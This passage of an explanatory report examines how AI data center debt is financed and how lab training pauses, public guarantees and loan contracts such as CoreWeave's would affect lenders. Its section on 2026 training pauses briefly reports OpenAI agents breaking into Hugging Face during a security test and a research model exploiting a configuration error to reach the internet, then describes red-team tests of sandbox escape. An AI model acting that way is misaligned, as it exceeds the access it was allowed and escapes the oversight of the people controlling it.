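Public lending has gone furthest in electricity, and much of the money comes from Japan. Under a trade deal, Japan agreed to put up to $550 billion into US infrastructure in return for lower tariffs. It has approved government loans for three huge gas plants in Ohio, Texas and Pennsylvania that are expected to power AI data centers. A Japanese state agency has also agreed to insure private banks' loans under the deal, which works much like a guarantee. The US government is likely to own the finished plants, according to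 Mint's *How a trade deal With Japan could change the face of US*.

OpenAI's Ohio campus is one project that benefits from this. The US government controls the campus's power supply, and the Energy Department is leasing federal land to the developer, according to Banyan Hill's investor newsletter *Who's Going to Pay for the AI Boom?* So the campus's lenders have Nvidia's guarantee for the rent, while public money helps solve the problem that delayed Oracle's campus in New Mexico.

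The Pentagon has discussed a loan of about $5 billion to Fluidstack, a neocloud that works with Google and Anthropic. According to 오's *美 국방부, AI '쩐주' 대열 합류*, a Korean summary of a Wall Street Journal report, Fluidstack would spend the money on US production of data center parts instead of new AI sites, and the terms were not final in September 2026. Such a loan would be close to what Lehane requested for manufacturers a year earlier.

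Regulators can help borrowers without spending anything. In the summer of 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission exempted some data center debt from key rules. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer argue that the exemption makes risky AI debt easier to package and sell.

### The argument for guarantees

Friar's two reasons in the interview were cheaper financing and competition with China over what she called almost "a national strategic asset". Lehane's letter also cites OpenAI's own analysis, which found that the first $1 trillion invested in AI infrastructure could add more than 5% to US economic output over three years. The estimate is weak evidence by itself because OpenAI would gain from a policy based on it.

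The argument from China is stronger for power lines and transformers than for data centers. A transformer factory or a gas plant can serve many customers, and a private lender may not want to wait years for a new factory to pay off. A data center leased to one lab mostly benefits that lab and its landlord. Altman made a similar distinction between chip factories and data centers built for private benefit.

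The White House's own account of the industry also weakens the case for guarantees. At the end of November 2026, Trump's economic adviser Kevin Hassett said that AI companies were "really printing money", according to Mint's *AI boom replicating a dot-com bubble?*. If so, they would not need taxpayers to back their debts. But Anthropic had an operating loss of nearly $1.3 billion in the first nine months of the year, despite positive operating cash flow of $6.6 billion.

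### The argument against

Warren objects that taxpayers would carry the risk while executives and investors kept the profit. In the example above, the owners risk $3 billion without a guarantee and $1 billion with one, but they keep all the gains either way.

A report by Matthew Scherer for the Open Markets Institute, a research group that campaigns against corporate monopolies, makes a longer case. Scherer expects AI companies to argue that they are strategically important and that their collapse would spread through the economy. He answers that the industry is not vital to the economy and that tech companies' failures would not spread as bank failures do. His second answer is weaker than it looks because, although tech companies have no depositors who can withdraw their money overnight, banks and life insurers have lent to their projects, and losses could spread through those lenders.

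Scherer uses law professor Cheryl Block's distinction between overt bailouts, such as loan guarantees and share purchases, and covert ones, such as tax relief or looser rules. He and Dylan Gyauch-Lewis apply it to a permitting bill that the Senate passed in November 2026. The bill contains no money for AI companies, but they see it as a covert bailout because it would write the industry's energy policies into law. That is a very broad use of the word, since faster permits would help a delayed project open but would not repay a lender if the tenant left.

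Scherer proposes that in a downturn the government let the companies' investors take their losses and address the harm through other policies. House progressives drafted a similar resolution in October 2026. It would have Congress refuse extra funds or "exceptional regulatory support" to companies and financial institutions facing collapse because of stress in the AI market, and support the Americans harmed by it, according to Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself'*. The sponsors had not yet introduced the resolution when the draft became public.

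In *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026), the Revolving Door Project asked Democrats to rule out public funds in advance, under any circumstance. The demand has support on the right too. In *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem*, a column for the conservative outlet Blaze Media, Horowitz argues that each commitment Washington makes now will make it harder to let investors take their losses later.

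A resolution passed today could not stop a later Congress from voting for a rescue in a crisis. It could still affect lending, because a lender who thinks a rescue is less likely will ask for a higher interest rate or a larger cushion against losses.

### What a guarantee would do to a pause

A government guarantee would remove one of the main financial objections to a pause. Lenders would have little to fear from a training pause, or even a halt in payments, because the government would repay them. They would have no reason to press a lab to keep training, and their bond prices should barely move if the lab announced a pause.

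Guarantees would shift the risk of default from lenders to the government, which is also the body most able to order a pause. Suppose the government has guaranteed $100 billion of data center debt, and officials are considering a one-year halt to training at every lab. They estimate that the halt would raise the chance of default by 20 percentage points and that the government would lose 40 cents on each dollar of defaulted debt, so the expected cost to the budget is $8 billion. Without guarantees, lenders would bear that cost and could lobby against the halt, but they would not decide whether to order it.

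Guarantees would also give the government a reason to discourage a spending halt. If a guaranteed loan lasted longer than the lab's contract, the government would want the lab to renew the contract. And because guarantees let developers borrow more against each campus, the government would have more debt to protect.

Owning equity would expose the government to losses sooner than guaranteeing debt would. If the government owned half of a lab worth $1 trillion and a training pause cut the lab's value by 20%, the public would lose $100 billion on paper, even if every lender were still being paid. In return, the government would have votes that it could use to bring about a pause. It may soon have a smaller exposure of this kind through gas plants it would own in Ohio, Texas and Pennsylvania, which need customers.

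A strict ban on bailouts could make a pause harder to impose. Scherer notes that governments often justify rescues by saying that the companies were innocent victims of an outside shock. Lenders to an overbuilt industry could hardly claim that after an ordinary crash, but they would have a much better claim if the government had ordered the labs to stop. If Congress had promised never to help them, they would have good reason to fight the order.

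The government could make a narrower promise to cover up to a year of interest, only during a pause it had ordered and only if the borrower could not pay. On the $7 billion loan in the example, that would cost at most $630 million. Lenders would still lose money if the tenant's business failed, so they would have to keep vetting borrowers.

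## What credit markets did when AI work was halted in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both halted some of their work between June and September 2026, and neither is known to have missed a payment during those halts. Debt tied to AI fell sharply in October and November, but bankers and investors mostly blamed causes other than the halts.

| Halt | What stopped | What went on | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
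| Anthropic, 12 June | All customers' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | All its other models | Fable 5 came back on 1 July |
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Two weeks of some reinforcement learning, and the largest planned run for longer | Smaller training runs, and sales | The hold on the largest run ended on 28 August |
| Anthropic, disclosed 31 August | Outside cybersecurity evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Other training, and sales | The training environments were due back after several weeks |
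| OpenAI, late September | Training of its most capable models | Products already on sale | Training resumed on 1 October |
| OpenAI, reported 28 September | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Sales of earlier models | OpenAI is not known to have set a new date |

### Anthropic's disabled models

On 12 June the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its two most capable models. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it could not separate foreign nationals from American users in real time, according to The Next Web's *The AI bubble didn't pop. It sent the bill*. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objected that applying the same standard to every lab would "essentially halt all new model deployments". According to MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models*, the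 department lifted the order on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to new safeguards, and some US operators of critical infrastructure had regained access to Mythos 5 a few days earlier.

This halt gave lenders more reason to worry than any of the others because it took products away from paying customers. But there seems to be no public sign that it moved bond, loan or swap prices, and no lender or rating agency is known to have commented on it.

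Three days before the order, Apollo announced the $35 billion financing for Anthropic's chips. Milbank (2026), the law firm that advised the investors, calls it the largest private financing ever. The investors had committed to provide the money over several years, and there is no report that they tried to delay it or change its price. But because the deal was private, they could have marked down their notes without outsiders knowing.

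Other AI borrowers had no trouble raising money that month. SpaceX sought $20 billion from bond investors and raised $25 billion, paying 1.1 to 1.75 percentage points more than US government bonds, according to GlobalCapital's *Bond market could define AI's winners and losers*. On 1 July, the day Fable 5 came back, the Universal Asset Owners newsletter *Who Gets Crowded Out When Big Tech Borrows a Trillion* (2026) described the investment-grade credit market as the tightest in three years, meaning investors were asking for very little extra interest.

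A contract that tracked the expected price of Anthropic's shares before their listing fell about 3.7%, The Next Web reported, equivalent to about $36 billion at the $965 billion valuation under discussion. Lenders had less to fear because Fable 5 was only three days old, so few customers could have come to depend on it. Anthropic also made an operating profit that quarter.

### The training pauses

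In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI then stopped research tasks in which its frontier models might run code, according to Eastmoney's *OpenAI：暂时放缓扩展速度 包括将对最新部署模型的强化学习训练暂停两周* (2026). On 18 August it announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest deployment models for two weeks. Its largest planned run stayed on hold while it tested safeguards on smaller ones, according to Eastmoney's *OpenAI暂缓大规模前沿强化学习训练 以加强安全监控* (2026). The hold ended on 28 August, according to OpenAI's September post *Path to Astra*.

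No known report ties a change in credit prices to OpenAI's pause of some AI training runs. Bond prices rose the day after the announcement. Chip makers' shares fell 5% on the day itself, but Associated Press' *Sinking AI stocks pull Wall Street further from its record* (2026) reported that AI shares were already falling that morning, and Eastmoney carried OpenAI's news in the afternoon, New York time. Arab48's *أزمة الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) attributed the pressure on shares to interest rates, inflation and the war with Iran. *Cybersecurity concerns prompt OpenAI to pause some AI training runs* (Deutscher, 2026) attributed the pause to security, so the pause gave lenders no new information about OpenAI's ability to pay.

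Anthropic described its own pause in a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. The pause was probably over by the autumn, and lenders do not seem to have responded to it.

OpenAI's September pause covered more of its work. One of its research models had used a configuration error to get limited internet access. According to the Press Trust of India, this happened on 20 September, so the pause lasted at most 11 days. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found before it resumed training.

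The pause's effect on credit prices, if any, is hard to separate from that of other news. On 24 September, during the pause, Bloomberg reported Oracle's force majeure notice in New Mexico, which was directly relevant to who would pay $18 billion of debt. CoreWeave's bonds fell to distressed prices in mid-October, when investors relying on OpenAI's public statements would have thought training was still paused, because OpenAI did not announce that it had resumed until 23 October. But Bloomberg did not mention the pause in its account of what worried the more than 30 bankers, fund managers and others involved in data center financing it spoke to.

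The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra could matter more to a lender, since a model that is never sold brings in no revenue. Reuters reported on 28 September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that the model had failed internal safety tests. The report also came within days of Oracle's notice, and there is no sign that it had a separate effect on credit prices.

### Why these halts are a weak test

A lab that pauses some training for two weeks keeps its customers and investors, who expect it to start again soon, and few if any of its computing contracts will expire in that time. A lab that pauses for two years could lose customers, funding and some of its computing capacity.

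The chips used as collateral would also lose value during a halt. At a depreciation rate of 40% a year, they would lose about 2% in a two-week pause and 64% in a two-year one, although the borrower would have repaid part of the loan by then.

The halts of 2026 suggest that lenders will not sell just because a lab announces a brief pause. Credit prices reacted more clearly to ordinary financial news. In early July, Amazon surprised investors with a $25 billion bond sale, and the extra yield on hyperscalers' bonds rose 6 to 15 basis points that day, according to Bank of America figures in Fortune (2026). Later that month, the price of insuring Oracle's debt reached a record as traders considered how cheap Chinese AI models might affect profits from renting out computing capacity, according to Axios' *The growing jitters over hyperscaler debt* (2026).

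### Amodei's call for a slowdown

On 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a deliberate, global slowdown in AI development. Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed with him. Shares in AI companies fell when markets opened on Monday, as the Associated Press's *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier* reported. Nvidia lost 3.4%, and SoftBank, which has borrowed heavily to invest in OpenAI, lost 10.7%.

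Some of those losses had other causes. Altman had said over the weekend that OpenAI would probably wait until 2027 to list its shares, which delayed a source of cash for SoftBank. The yield on ten-year US government bonds also briefly reached 5% that day. Most of the available evidence is about shares, so it is unclear how much AI companies' bonds or swaps moved.

Business software shares outperformed chip makers' shares by almost 10 percentage points, the widest one-day gap on record, according to CMC Markets' *Postponing the AI apocalypse*. Share investors seem to have expected a slowdown to reduce spending on chips and temporarily ease the competition software companies face from AI.

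*Dreams of an AI slowdown won't keep the bond market safe*, a column in the bond-market publication GlobalCapital, argued that a slowdown was "unlikely to lead to lower capex", or capital spending. Amodei had not asked labs to stop selling AI. Even if all research stopped, the column argued, more people and companies would use the existing models, and running them would still take a huge amount of computing capacity. Hyperscalers would therefore keep borrowing, and a fall in AI companies' value would still hurt bondholders.

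The argument is plausible over several years but weaker over a few months. Tom's Hardware estimated that serving customers took up at most a third of Anthropic's computing. If the rest of its work stopped, customers would need to use about three times as much computing to take up the freed capacity. At the rate Anthropic's revenue grew in the third quarter, that would take about nine months, assuming usage grows as fast as revenue and customers stay with a lab that has stopped improving its models. In the meantime the lab would have little reason to order more capacity, so developers without a tenant would suffer first.

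The investor Michael Burry explained the call differently, describing the warnings as a "cover for real uncontrollable slowing growth", according to CMC Markets. If he was right, lenders should have worried about the labs' income whether or not anyone paused. Anthropic's accounts do not support his claim so far, since its revenue grew 47% in the quarter that included the call.

### The sell-off, issuer by issuer

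Investors were already uneasy before the autumn. In April, a CoreWeave note due in 2031 fell to a record low of 98.63 cents on the dollar, according to Treasury & Risk (2026). In July, Moody's analysts wrote that credit measures were "still very strong for most of these companies" but that heavy spending was changing their balance sheets. By 4 November, CoreWeave's debt due in 2031 was trading as low as 79.5 cents.

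Reuters measured the selloff across the sector by comparing the *spreads* of 110 bonds, meaning the extra yield that each bond pays over a safe benchmark. CNA carried the analysis on 2 December as *AI debt selloff exposes growing divide in financing its growth*. The figures for groups of bonds, and for CoreWeave and Oracle, are medians.

| Bonds | Rise in spread over three months, in basis points |
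|---|---|
| CoreWeave, unsecured | 557 |
| Galaxy's Helios campus, leased to CoreWeave | 290 |
| Oracle | 178 |
| Data center projects as a group | 118 |
| Black Pearl Compute, which leases a site to Amazon | 61 |
| Chip makers | 30 |
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | 15 |

A data center project that sold $1 billion of new bonds after the median rise in spreads would pay about $11.8 million more in interest each year than if it had sold them before. The rise in Alphabet's spread would have added $1.5 million a year on the same amount.

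Galaxy and Black Pearl both borrowed to build single-tenant data centers, but Galaxy's spread rose almost five times as much. Investors seem to have judged the debt by the tenants more than by the buildings. Broadcom had the highest spread of the five chip makers Reuters examined, at 123 basis points, and investors mentioned its promise to cover part of Anthropic's leases.

Credit default swaps, which insure against default, became more expensive even for very profitable companies. In the month to early November, their price rose 76% for Nvidia, 49% for Broadcom and 44% for Amazon, according to UA.News. Insuring $10 million of Nvidia's debt for a year still cost about $139,000, less than half as much as for Oracle. Swaps on SpaceX and Meta also reached record prices in late October, Bloomberg reported.

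New borrowers had to pay much higher yields. By the start of November, at least 18 data center financings in the junk bond and loan markets yielded 10% or more. The neocloud Volta had to offer more than 11% on a $5 billion loan that JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs were selling. John Yovanovic of MetLife Investment Management complained that banks kept selling new debt on better terms for buyers, which lowered the value of the debt investors already held.

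Stronger companies could still borrow large sums. Goldman Sachs counted $67 billion of AI-related bonds in five sales between 29 October and early November. Even CoreWeave found plenty of buyers for its Meta-backed loan at the end of November. Reuters reported that the gap between stronger and weaker borrowers was still widening in December.

### Weighing the causes

**Doubts about revenue** explain the pattern in the table well. Bond investors worried that data centers would earn returns too slowly to justify the debt, and the largest losses were on bonds whose repayment depends on future income. OpenAI's revenue mattered especially because so many developers expect to be paid from it. *The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers* (Parekh, 2026) summarizes a Financial Times report on one of them, SB Energy, which is majority-owned by SoftBank. The company needs $174 billion to fulfill contracts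 worth $430 billion, mostly with OpenAI, and has not yet finished a data center, according to the report.

**Delayed listings** deprive companies of money that would protect their lenders. SB Energy paused its listing, and share sales by the AI infrastructure companies Nscale, Firmus and Elice ran into trouble. The sell-off partly caused these delays, since few investors want to buy shares in a company that may be unable to borrow. Anthropic's share sale went ahead in November, so a lab with fast-growing revenue could still sell shares.

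**Interest rates** rose for every borrower. The safest data center bonds yielded less than 5% at the start of 2026 and close to 7% by October, according to Morgan Stanley's Carolyn Campbell. That increase is a serious problem for landlords whose rent is fixed for years. But a spread measures only the yield above that of safe bonds, so higher rates alone cannot explain why CoreWeave's spread rose 37 times as much as Alphabet's. On 22 October, CoreWeave's shares fell 10.1% on worries about its debt even though US government bond yields dropped sharply, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sharp drops for AI stocks overwhelm markets worldwide as oil prices jump* (2026).

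**Lenders' limits** help explain why prices had to fall so far to attract buyers. A large European bank told Bloomberg that it was near its lending limit for the sector and that selling loans or passing on their risk could take five months. Some insurers that share the risk on these loans had also reached or were near their limits. According to figures relayed by Parekh, worldwide sales of AI debt fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September. Those figures probably overstate the change, because SpaceX's bonds and the financing for Anthropic's chips would account for more than half of June's total if it includes both.

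**Power delays can trigger exit rights**, because a customer can often leave if a building is late. One hedge fund turned down a deal after finding that the customer could leave if the project ran more than three months late. Lawyers told Bloomberg about other contracts with a 180-day limit. Anthropic can abandon a $45 billion deal with Nscale if a large project in West Virginia slips. In late November, S&P lowered its rating on Edged Compute's bonds from BB+ to BB because a delayed power line had pushed the opening of its Chicago site into 2028.

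Oracle's notice and the confusion over OpenAI's revenue probably started the sell-off. Limits on lenders then made it worse, because many of the usual buyers already held as much AI debt as they could.

### Elections and limits on building

The sell-off was already several weeks old when the US held its midterm elections on 3 November. Gina Hinojosa, who had called for an immediate moratorium on data center development, won the governorship of Texas. Amy Acton in Ohio and Keisha Lance Bottoms in Georgia, who had also campaigned to slow construction, won too. Hindustan Times reported that CoreWeave's unsecured bonds fell the next day, some of them to new lows.

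Goldman Sachs estimated that moratoriums could affect 45% of planned US data center capacity, much of it in Texas. Local resistance had been growing well before the vote. More than 1,000 communities had tried to restrict AI infrastructure in 2026, according to Financial Times research cited by Parekh. The data firm RegLayer counted at least 47 large projects that developers had delayed or withdrawn, or that officials had blocked. In October, Bernstein analysts thought only about 35% of the planned US projects were credible.

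A moratorium on building could cause lenders losses that a training pause would not. Suppose a lender has put $2 billion into a data center that is due to open on 1 March, and the customer can leave if the opening is more than 90 days late. The state then stops construction for six months. By June the customer can leave without owing rent, and the lender has a building that nobody is allowed to finish. If the customer had stopped training models instead, it would still owe rent from 1 March.

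The effect on data centers that are already open would be the opposite. If developers could not add capacity, existing data centers would be scarcer, and a landlord who lost a tenant could find a new one more easily. CoreWeave has both kinds of exposure, but most of the power it has contracted is not yet in use, which may be why its bonds fell.

Analysts thought the elections could slow the borrowing but were unlikely to stop it, according to MarketWatch's *Data centers run on debt* (2026). In the same week, Goldman Sachs forecast that hyperscalers would issue $440 billion of debt in 2027, almost 50% more than it had counted so far in 2026. Bank of America expected all AI-related debt sales to rise 31% to $685 billion in 2027, then fall to $531 billion in 2028.

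## Would a pause count as a default?

No lender is known to have declared a default over the halts of 2026. Whether lenders could do so in a longer halt depends on the lab's contract to pay for computing capacity and the chip owner's contract to repay its lenders. CoreWeave has filed examples of both kinds of contract with the US securities regulator, with some passages redacted.

Sam Altman signed CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement*, which is public, for OpenAI in May 2025. CoreWeave's *Credit Agreement* (2026) contains the terms of DDTL 5.0, its $3.1 billion chip loan of May 2026. OpenAI may not be one of the customers behind that loan, but the two documents still show how a lab's decision could cause trouble for a lender.

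### What OpenAI owes during a pause

Under the published text, OpenAI cannot end the agreement just because it no longer needs the chips. Outside emergencies, either side can end it only if the other commits a serious breach and fails to fix it, or becomes insolvent. OpenAI has promised to pay for capacity but not to train models on it, so a training pause would not breach the agreement. CoreWeave's annual report, as quoted in *CoreWeave SEC Filings, Annotated*, describes its committed contracts as typically take-or-pay, "requiring payment regardless of the level of utilization".

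OpenAI could use the idle chips to run its existing products, but it could not rent them to another company without CoreWeave's consent. It must also warn CoreWeave if it expects to be unable to pay its fees within the next four months. A pause that scared off investors could therefore lead to a formal warning well before a missed payment.

If OpenAI stopped paying for any of the capacity it rents under its agreement with CoreWeave, CoreWeave could first suspend its service and later terminate the whole agreement, including every order under it. OpenAI would also owe a termination payment, less whatever CoreWeave earned by selling the chips or renting them to someone else. These rights apply only to fees that OpenAI does not dispute in good faith, so a billing dispute could delay CoreWeave's use of them.

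### Missed payments and coverage tests

The borrower under DDTL 5.0, a CoreWeave subsidiary, defaults if it misses a principal payment or is more than three business days late with interest. A missed payment by the lab is a different event, because the subsidiary might have other money to pay its lenders.

Lenders would probably see a broken covenant first. The subsidiary's income after running costs must be at least 1.35 times its debt payments, tested monthly over the previous three months. It must also keep a reserve equal to three months' interest and one month's principal. Both tests depend on cash, so a customer that keeps paying for idle chips does not cause a breach. A spending halt could cause a breach only after a contract ended, while a payment halt could cause one within a month or two.

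CoreWeave, the parent company, can repair a breach by putting new money into the subsidiary. It has 30 days after a payment date to cover a cash shortfall, and lenders can't demand early repayment during that period. It can do this as often as it likes until a cutoff date, and after that in only three months out of any four. In the meantime, the subsidiary can't send its surplus cash to the parent, so the parent's bondholders could be affected before the subsidiary's lenders lose anything.

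DDTL 5.0 has no continuing *loan-to-value* test, which would compare the debt with the chips' current market value. Lenders financed up to about 71% of the equipment's cost, plus fees, and the agreement writes the chips down in equal steps over six years. If a pause halved the price of used chips, the lenders' collateral would be worth less but they would gain no new right to demand repayment, whereas SoftBank's margin lenders would gain one if OpenAI's shares lost value.

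### Material adverse change

Some loans have a *material adverse change* clause, which lets lenders act if the borrower's business gets much worse. DDTL 5.0 defines a similar "Material Adverse Effect", but such an effect is not an event of default by itself. It only limits other triggers, so a customer's breach, for example, counts only if it could reasonably be expected to have such an effect on the subsidiary.

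The definition covers harm to the subsidiary's business or its ability to repay. A lab's announcement of a pause would not qualify if the lab kept paying. Doubts about CoreWeave's other customers would not qualify either, unless they affected this subsidiary.

Clauses like this usually matter more while a borrower is still drawing a loan. CoreWeave's right to draw on DDTL 5.0 ended on 30 September 2026. A developer halfway through construction would be at greater risk, because a pause by its future tenant might give the bank a reason to stop lending before the building was finished.

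### Losing the customer's contract

A customer's departure would be the fastest way for a lab's halt to cause a default. Under DDTL 5.0, the consequences depend on how the contract ends:

- **It expires on schedule.** This is not an event of default, although the loss of income may break the coverage test.
- **Someone cancels it completely.** This is an event of default, and the borrower has no right to avoid it by finding a new customer.
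- **The customer stops paying.** This is an event of default if it would do serious harm to the subsidiary, but the subsidiary has 90 days to find a comparable customer.
- **A government or court suspends it.** This is also an event of default unless the subsidiary finds a replacement within 90 days.

CoreWeave therefore has a reason to keep a nonpaying lab's contract alive while it looks for another customer. It is somewhat unclear what happens if only one customer leaves. Two customer agreements support the loan, and the cancellation clause refers to them together, so CoreWeave could argue that losing one isn't enough.

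Lenders also have some say over any discount for a pause, though a lab could pause without asking them. Suppose a lab asks CoreWeave to waive six months of fees while the lab improves its safety measures. CoreWeave might agree to keep a valuable customer, but if the waiver could seriously harm the subsidiary, CoreWeave would need the consent of lenders holding more than half of the loan.

### Cross-default and insolvency

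The cross-default clause in DDTL 5.0 covers debts above $35 million owed by the borrowing subsidiary, its subsidiaries and the holding company directly above it. It leaves out the parent, CoreWeave, Inc., which could therefore miss a payment on its bonds without triggering the clause. However, another clause makes a "Guarantor Trigger Event" a default. That term is defined in a separate guarantee agreement and could include a default or bankruptcy at the parent.

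A default could also spread from a subsidiary to its parent. Under the terms of corporate bonds, the issuer is often in default if lenders demand early repayment of a large loan it has guaranteed. If CoreWeave's bonds contain such a clause and one lab stopped paying, a subsidiary could default first, followed by CoreWeave itself.

A lab's bankruptcy is not on the loan's list of defaults, but it could lead to a default through the customer contract. CoreWeave's own bankruptcy could also hurt the lenders, because OpenAI's agreement lets either side terminate if the other becomes the subject of a bankruptcy petition. US bankruptcy law often prevents customers from using such a clause against a bankrupt supplier, but customers could still stop paying if CoreWeave could no longer run the chips.

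If the subsidiary goes bankrupt, the whole loan falls due automatically. After any other event of default, lenders holding more than half of the loan can demand full repayment but do not have to. Until May 2029 the subsidiary would also owe a premium, which is 2% in the loan's second year, or up to $62 million on the full $3.1 billion.

### Could a lab claim force majeure?

A company claiming force majeure must usually show that the event was outside its control and that it gave prompt notice, tried to limit the damage and resumed as soon as it could. A lab that chose to pause for safety reasons would fail the first requirement because the pause was its own decision, even if the danger was real.

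Anthropic could try to argue that its public purpose, "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI", left it no choice but to pause. A supplier could answer that Anthropic adopted that purpose itself and that nobody outside the company had ordered the pause. An agreement among all the labs to pause together would have the same weakness, because the labs would have chosen to make it.

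OpenAI would face another obstacle with CoreWeave because the force majeure clause in their agreement does not excuse payment. The clause does cover "government actions or restrictions", so what OpenAI owed would depend on which company the government ordered to stop.

| Who stops | Does OpenAI owe fees? | Can OpenAI leave? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, by choice | Yes | No |
| OpenAI, because the government forbids training | Yes, while CoreWeave supplies the chips | Probably not |
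| CoreWeave, because a regulator makes it shut off the service | No, until the service resumes | Probably, after 30 days |

In the second case, OpenAI could argue that the order had caused a "failure" under the agreement, allowing it to leave after 30 days. But OpenAI has no duty to use the chips, so leaving them idle isn't a failure to perform. The Commerce Department's June 2026 order to Anthropic was of this type, since it restricted access to the models and did not shut down any data centers.

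CoreWeave would do much worse in the third case. It would lose its fees but still owe its lenders, and if OpenAI left, it would have to refund any unearned prepayments. If the same thing happened to the customers behind DDTL 5.0, the subsidiary would have 90 days to find a replacement, which could be impossible if the shutdown applied to every lab. OpenAI would still owe its fees if its own breach of the agreement were the only reason for the regulator's demand.

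New York law governs the agreement, and the state's courts interpret these clauses narrowly. In *Kel Kim v. Central Markets* (1987), New York's highest court held a roller-rink operator to a lease that required liability insurance, even though the operator could no longer buy enough coverage. During the COVID-19 pandemic, shops that the government had closed argued that their leases had lost their purpose, but New York courts mostly made them pay rent. A lab that was forbidden to train but could still serve customers would have a weaker case than a closed shop.

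Other contracts may have more lenient terms. With its September notice in New Mexico, Oracle tried to postpone rent, which OpenAI's agreement with CoreWeave would not allow while the customer was still receiving service. Suppliers could also argue that a government order was foreseeable, especially if the contract was signed after US lawmakers proposed shutdown powers in July 2026. A lab that wants to be able to pause cheaply would be wise to negotiate a clause covering pauses before signing.

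### When a credit default swap would pay

Lenders can have the right to demand repayment without any credit default swap paying out. The International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), the industry body for these contracts, publishes standard definitions of the credit events that trigger a payout. Standard contracts on US companies cover two events, bankruptcy and failure to pay. Failure to pay usually requires a missed payment of at least $1 million on borrowed money, and any grace period must have run out. A committee of dealers and investors decides whether an event has occurred.

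A voluntary pause is neither of these events, and a broken covenant isn't either. A missed payment for rent or computing normally doesn't count, because the company didn't borrow that money. If OpenAI stopped paying Oracle, swaps on Oracle would become more expensive but would not pay out while Oracle kept making payments on its own bonds and loans.

A pause could still lead to a credit event at CoreWeave through its guarantees. CoreWeave's annual report, as quoted in *CoreWeave SEC Filings, Annotated*, describes the parent as guaranteeing the early chip loans "unconditionally". One of them, DDTL 3.0, pays for equipment that serves OpenAI, according to Latham & Watkins (2025). CoreWeave's *First Amendment to Credit Agreement and Parent Guarantee and Pledge Agreement* (2026) names CoreWeave, Inc. as the guarantor. Events could happen in this order:

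1. OpenAI pauses training, loses customers to a rival and runs short of money.
2. It stops paying CoreWeave.
3. The subsidiary uses up its cash and misses a loan payment.
4. The lenders ask the parent to pay under its guarantee.
5. The parent doesn't pay, and any grace period runs out.

Credit default swaps on CoreWeave would probably pay out at the fifth step, because the standard terms for US companies cover a parent's guarantee of its subsidiary's debt. They would pay out sooner if CoreWeave itself filed for bankruptcy.

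Swaps on Oracle would protect the banks behind the Stargate sites less well, because Oracle did not take out the site loans and is not known to have guaranteed them. For example, a bank might lend $500 million toward the New Mexico campus and buy the same amount of protection on Oracle. If Oracle and the landlord then had a dispute over delayed rent, and the landlord's SPV defaulted while Oracle kept paying its bondholders, the bank would lose money on its loan and receive nothing from the swap.

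The rules differ for SoftBank, because standard contracts on Japanese companies usually cover restructuring as well. If a fall in OpenAI's value led SoftBank to renegotiate its debts on worse terms for lenders, swaps on its debt might pay out without a missed payment.

Some lenders may also want a default because they own more credit protection than debt. DDTL 5.0 defines a "Net Short Lender" in a section that refers to ISDA's definitions. Clauses about such lenders usually take away their votes so that they can't push a borrower into default to collect a payout.

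### Who must still pay

The table shows who owes the money under each kind of halt. An industry-wide pause would have the same effects as a training pause or a spending halt, unless a law changed the contracts.

| Financing | Training pause | Spending halt | Payment halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperion bonds | Meta, from 2029 | Meta, then its guarantee if it leaves | Nobody else, so the venture must sue Meta |
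| CoreWeave's DDTL 3.0 | OpenAI | OpenAI, until after the loan is due | The subsidiary, then CoreWeave, Inc. |
| CoreWeave's DDTL 4.0 | Meta | Meta, until the loan is due | The subsidiary, with limited guarantees from CoreWeave, Inc. |
| CoreWeave's DDTL 5.5 | Its customers | Its customers for about three years, then any new ones | The subsidiary, perhaps with help from CoreWeave, Inc. |
| Stargate site loans | Oracle, with money from OpenAI | Oracle, for the full lease | Oracle, from its other income |
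| Anthropic's June chip notes | Anthropic | Anthropic, until the lease ends | Broadcom, for most of the senior notes, if the chips sell for too little |
| Anthropic's Texas campus | Anthropic | Anthropic, until its leases end | Google, up to a limit, once the campus is complete |
| SpaceX's bonds | SpaceX | SpaceX | Nobody else |
| SoftBank's loan against OpenAI shares | SoftBank, perhaps early | SoftBank, perhaps early | SoftBank |

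In the row for SpaceX, the lab and the borrower are the same company, so stopping payments would be a default on the bonds themselves. In most other rows, lenders can turn to another company or at least some collateral.

DDTL 4.0 also has a large cushion. The contracts behind the $8.5 billion loan are worth at least $19 billion, according to Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026). Some of that money must cover running costs, but a modest cut in Meta's payments would not necessarily leave too little to repay the lenders.

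### A lab that halves its spending

This example uses invented amounts and the covenants of DDTL 5.0. A lab rents chips from a neocloud's subsidiary under two equal contracts that total $100 million a month. One contract ends in June and the other three years later.

The subsidiary spends $20 million a month on rent, electricity and upkeep, which leaves $80 million. It pays its lenders $50 million a month, of which $40 million is principal, so its coverage ratio is 80 divided by 50, or 1.6. The remaining $30 million a month goes to the neocloud's parent company. The subsidiary will owe its lenders $1.44 billion at the end of June.

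Now the lab wants to halve its computing. If half the chips are idle, running costs fall to $15 million a month.

| What the lab does | It pays each month | Left for debt payments | Coverage after three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves half the chips idle but pays for them all | $100 million | $85 million | 1.7 |
| Lets the first contract expire | $50 million | $35 million | 0.7 |
| Stops paying on one contract before it ends | $50 million | $35 million | 0.7 |

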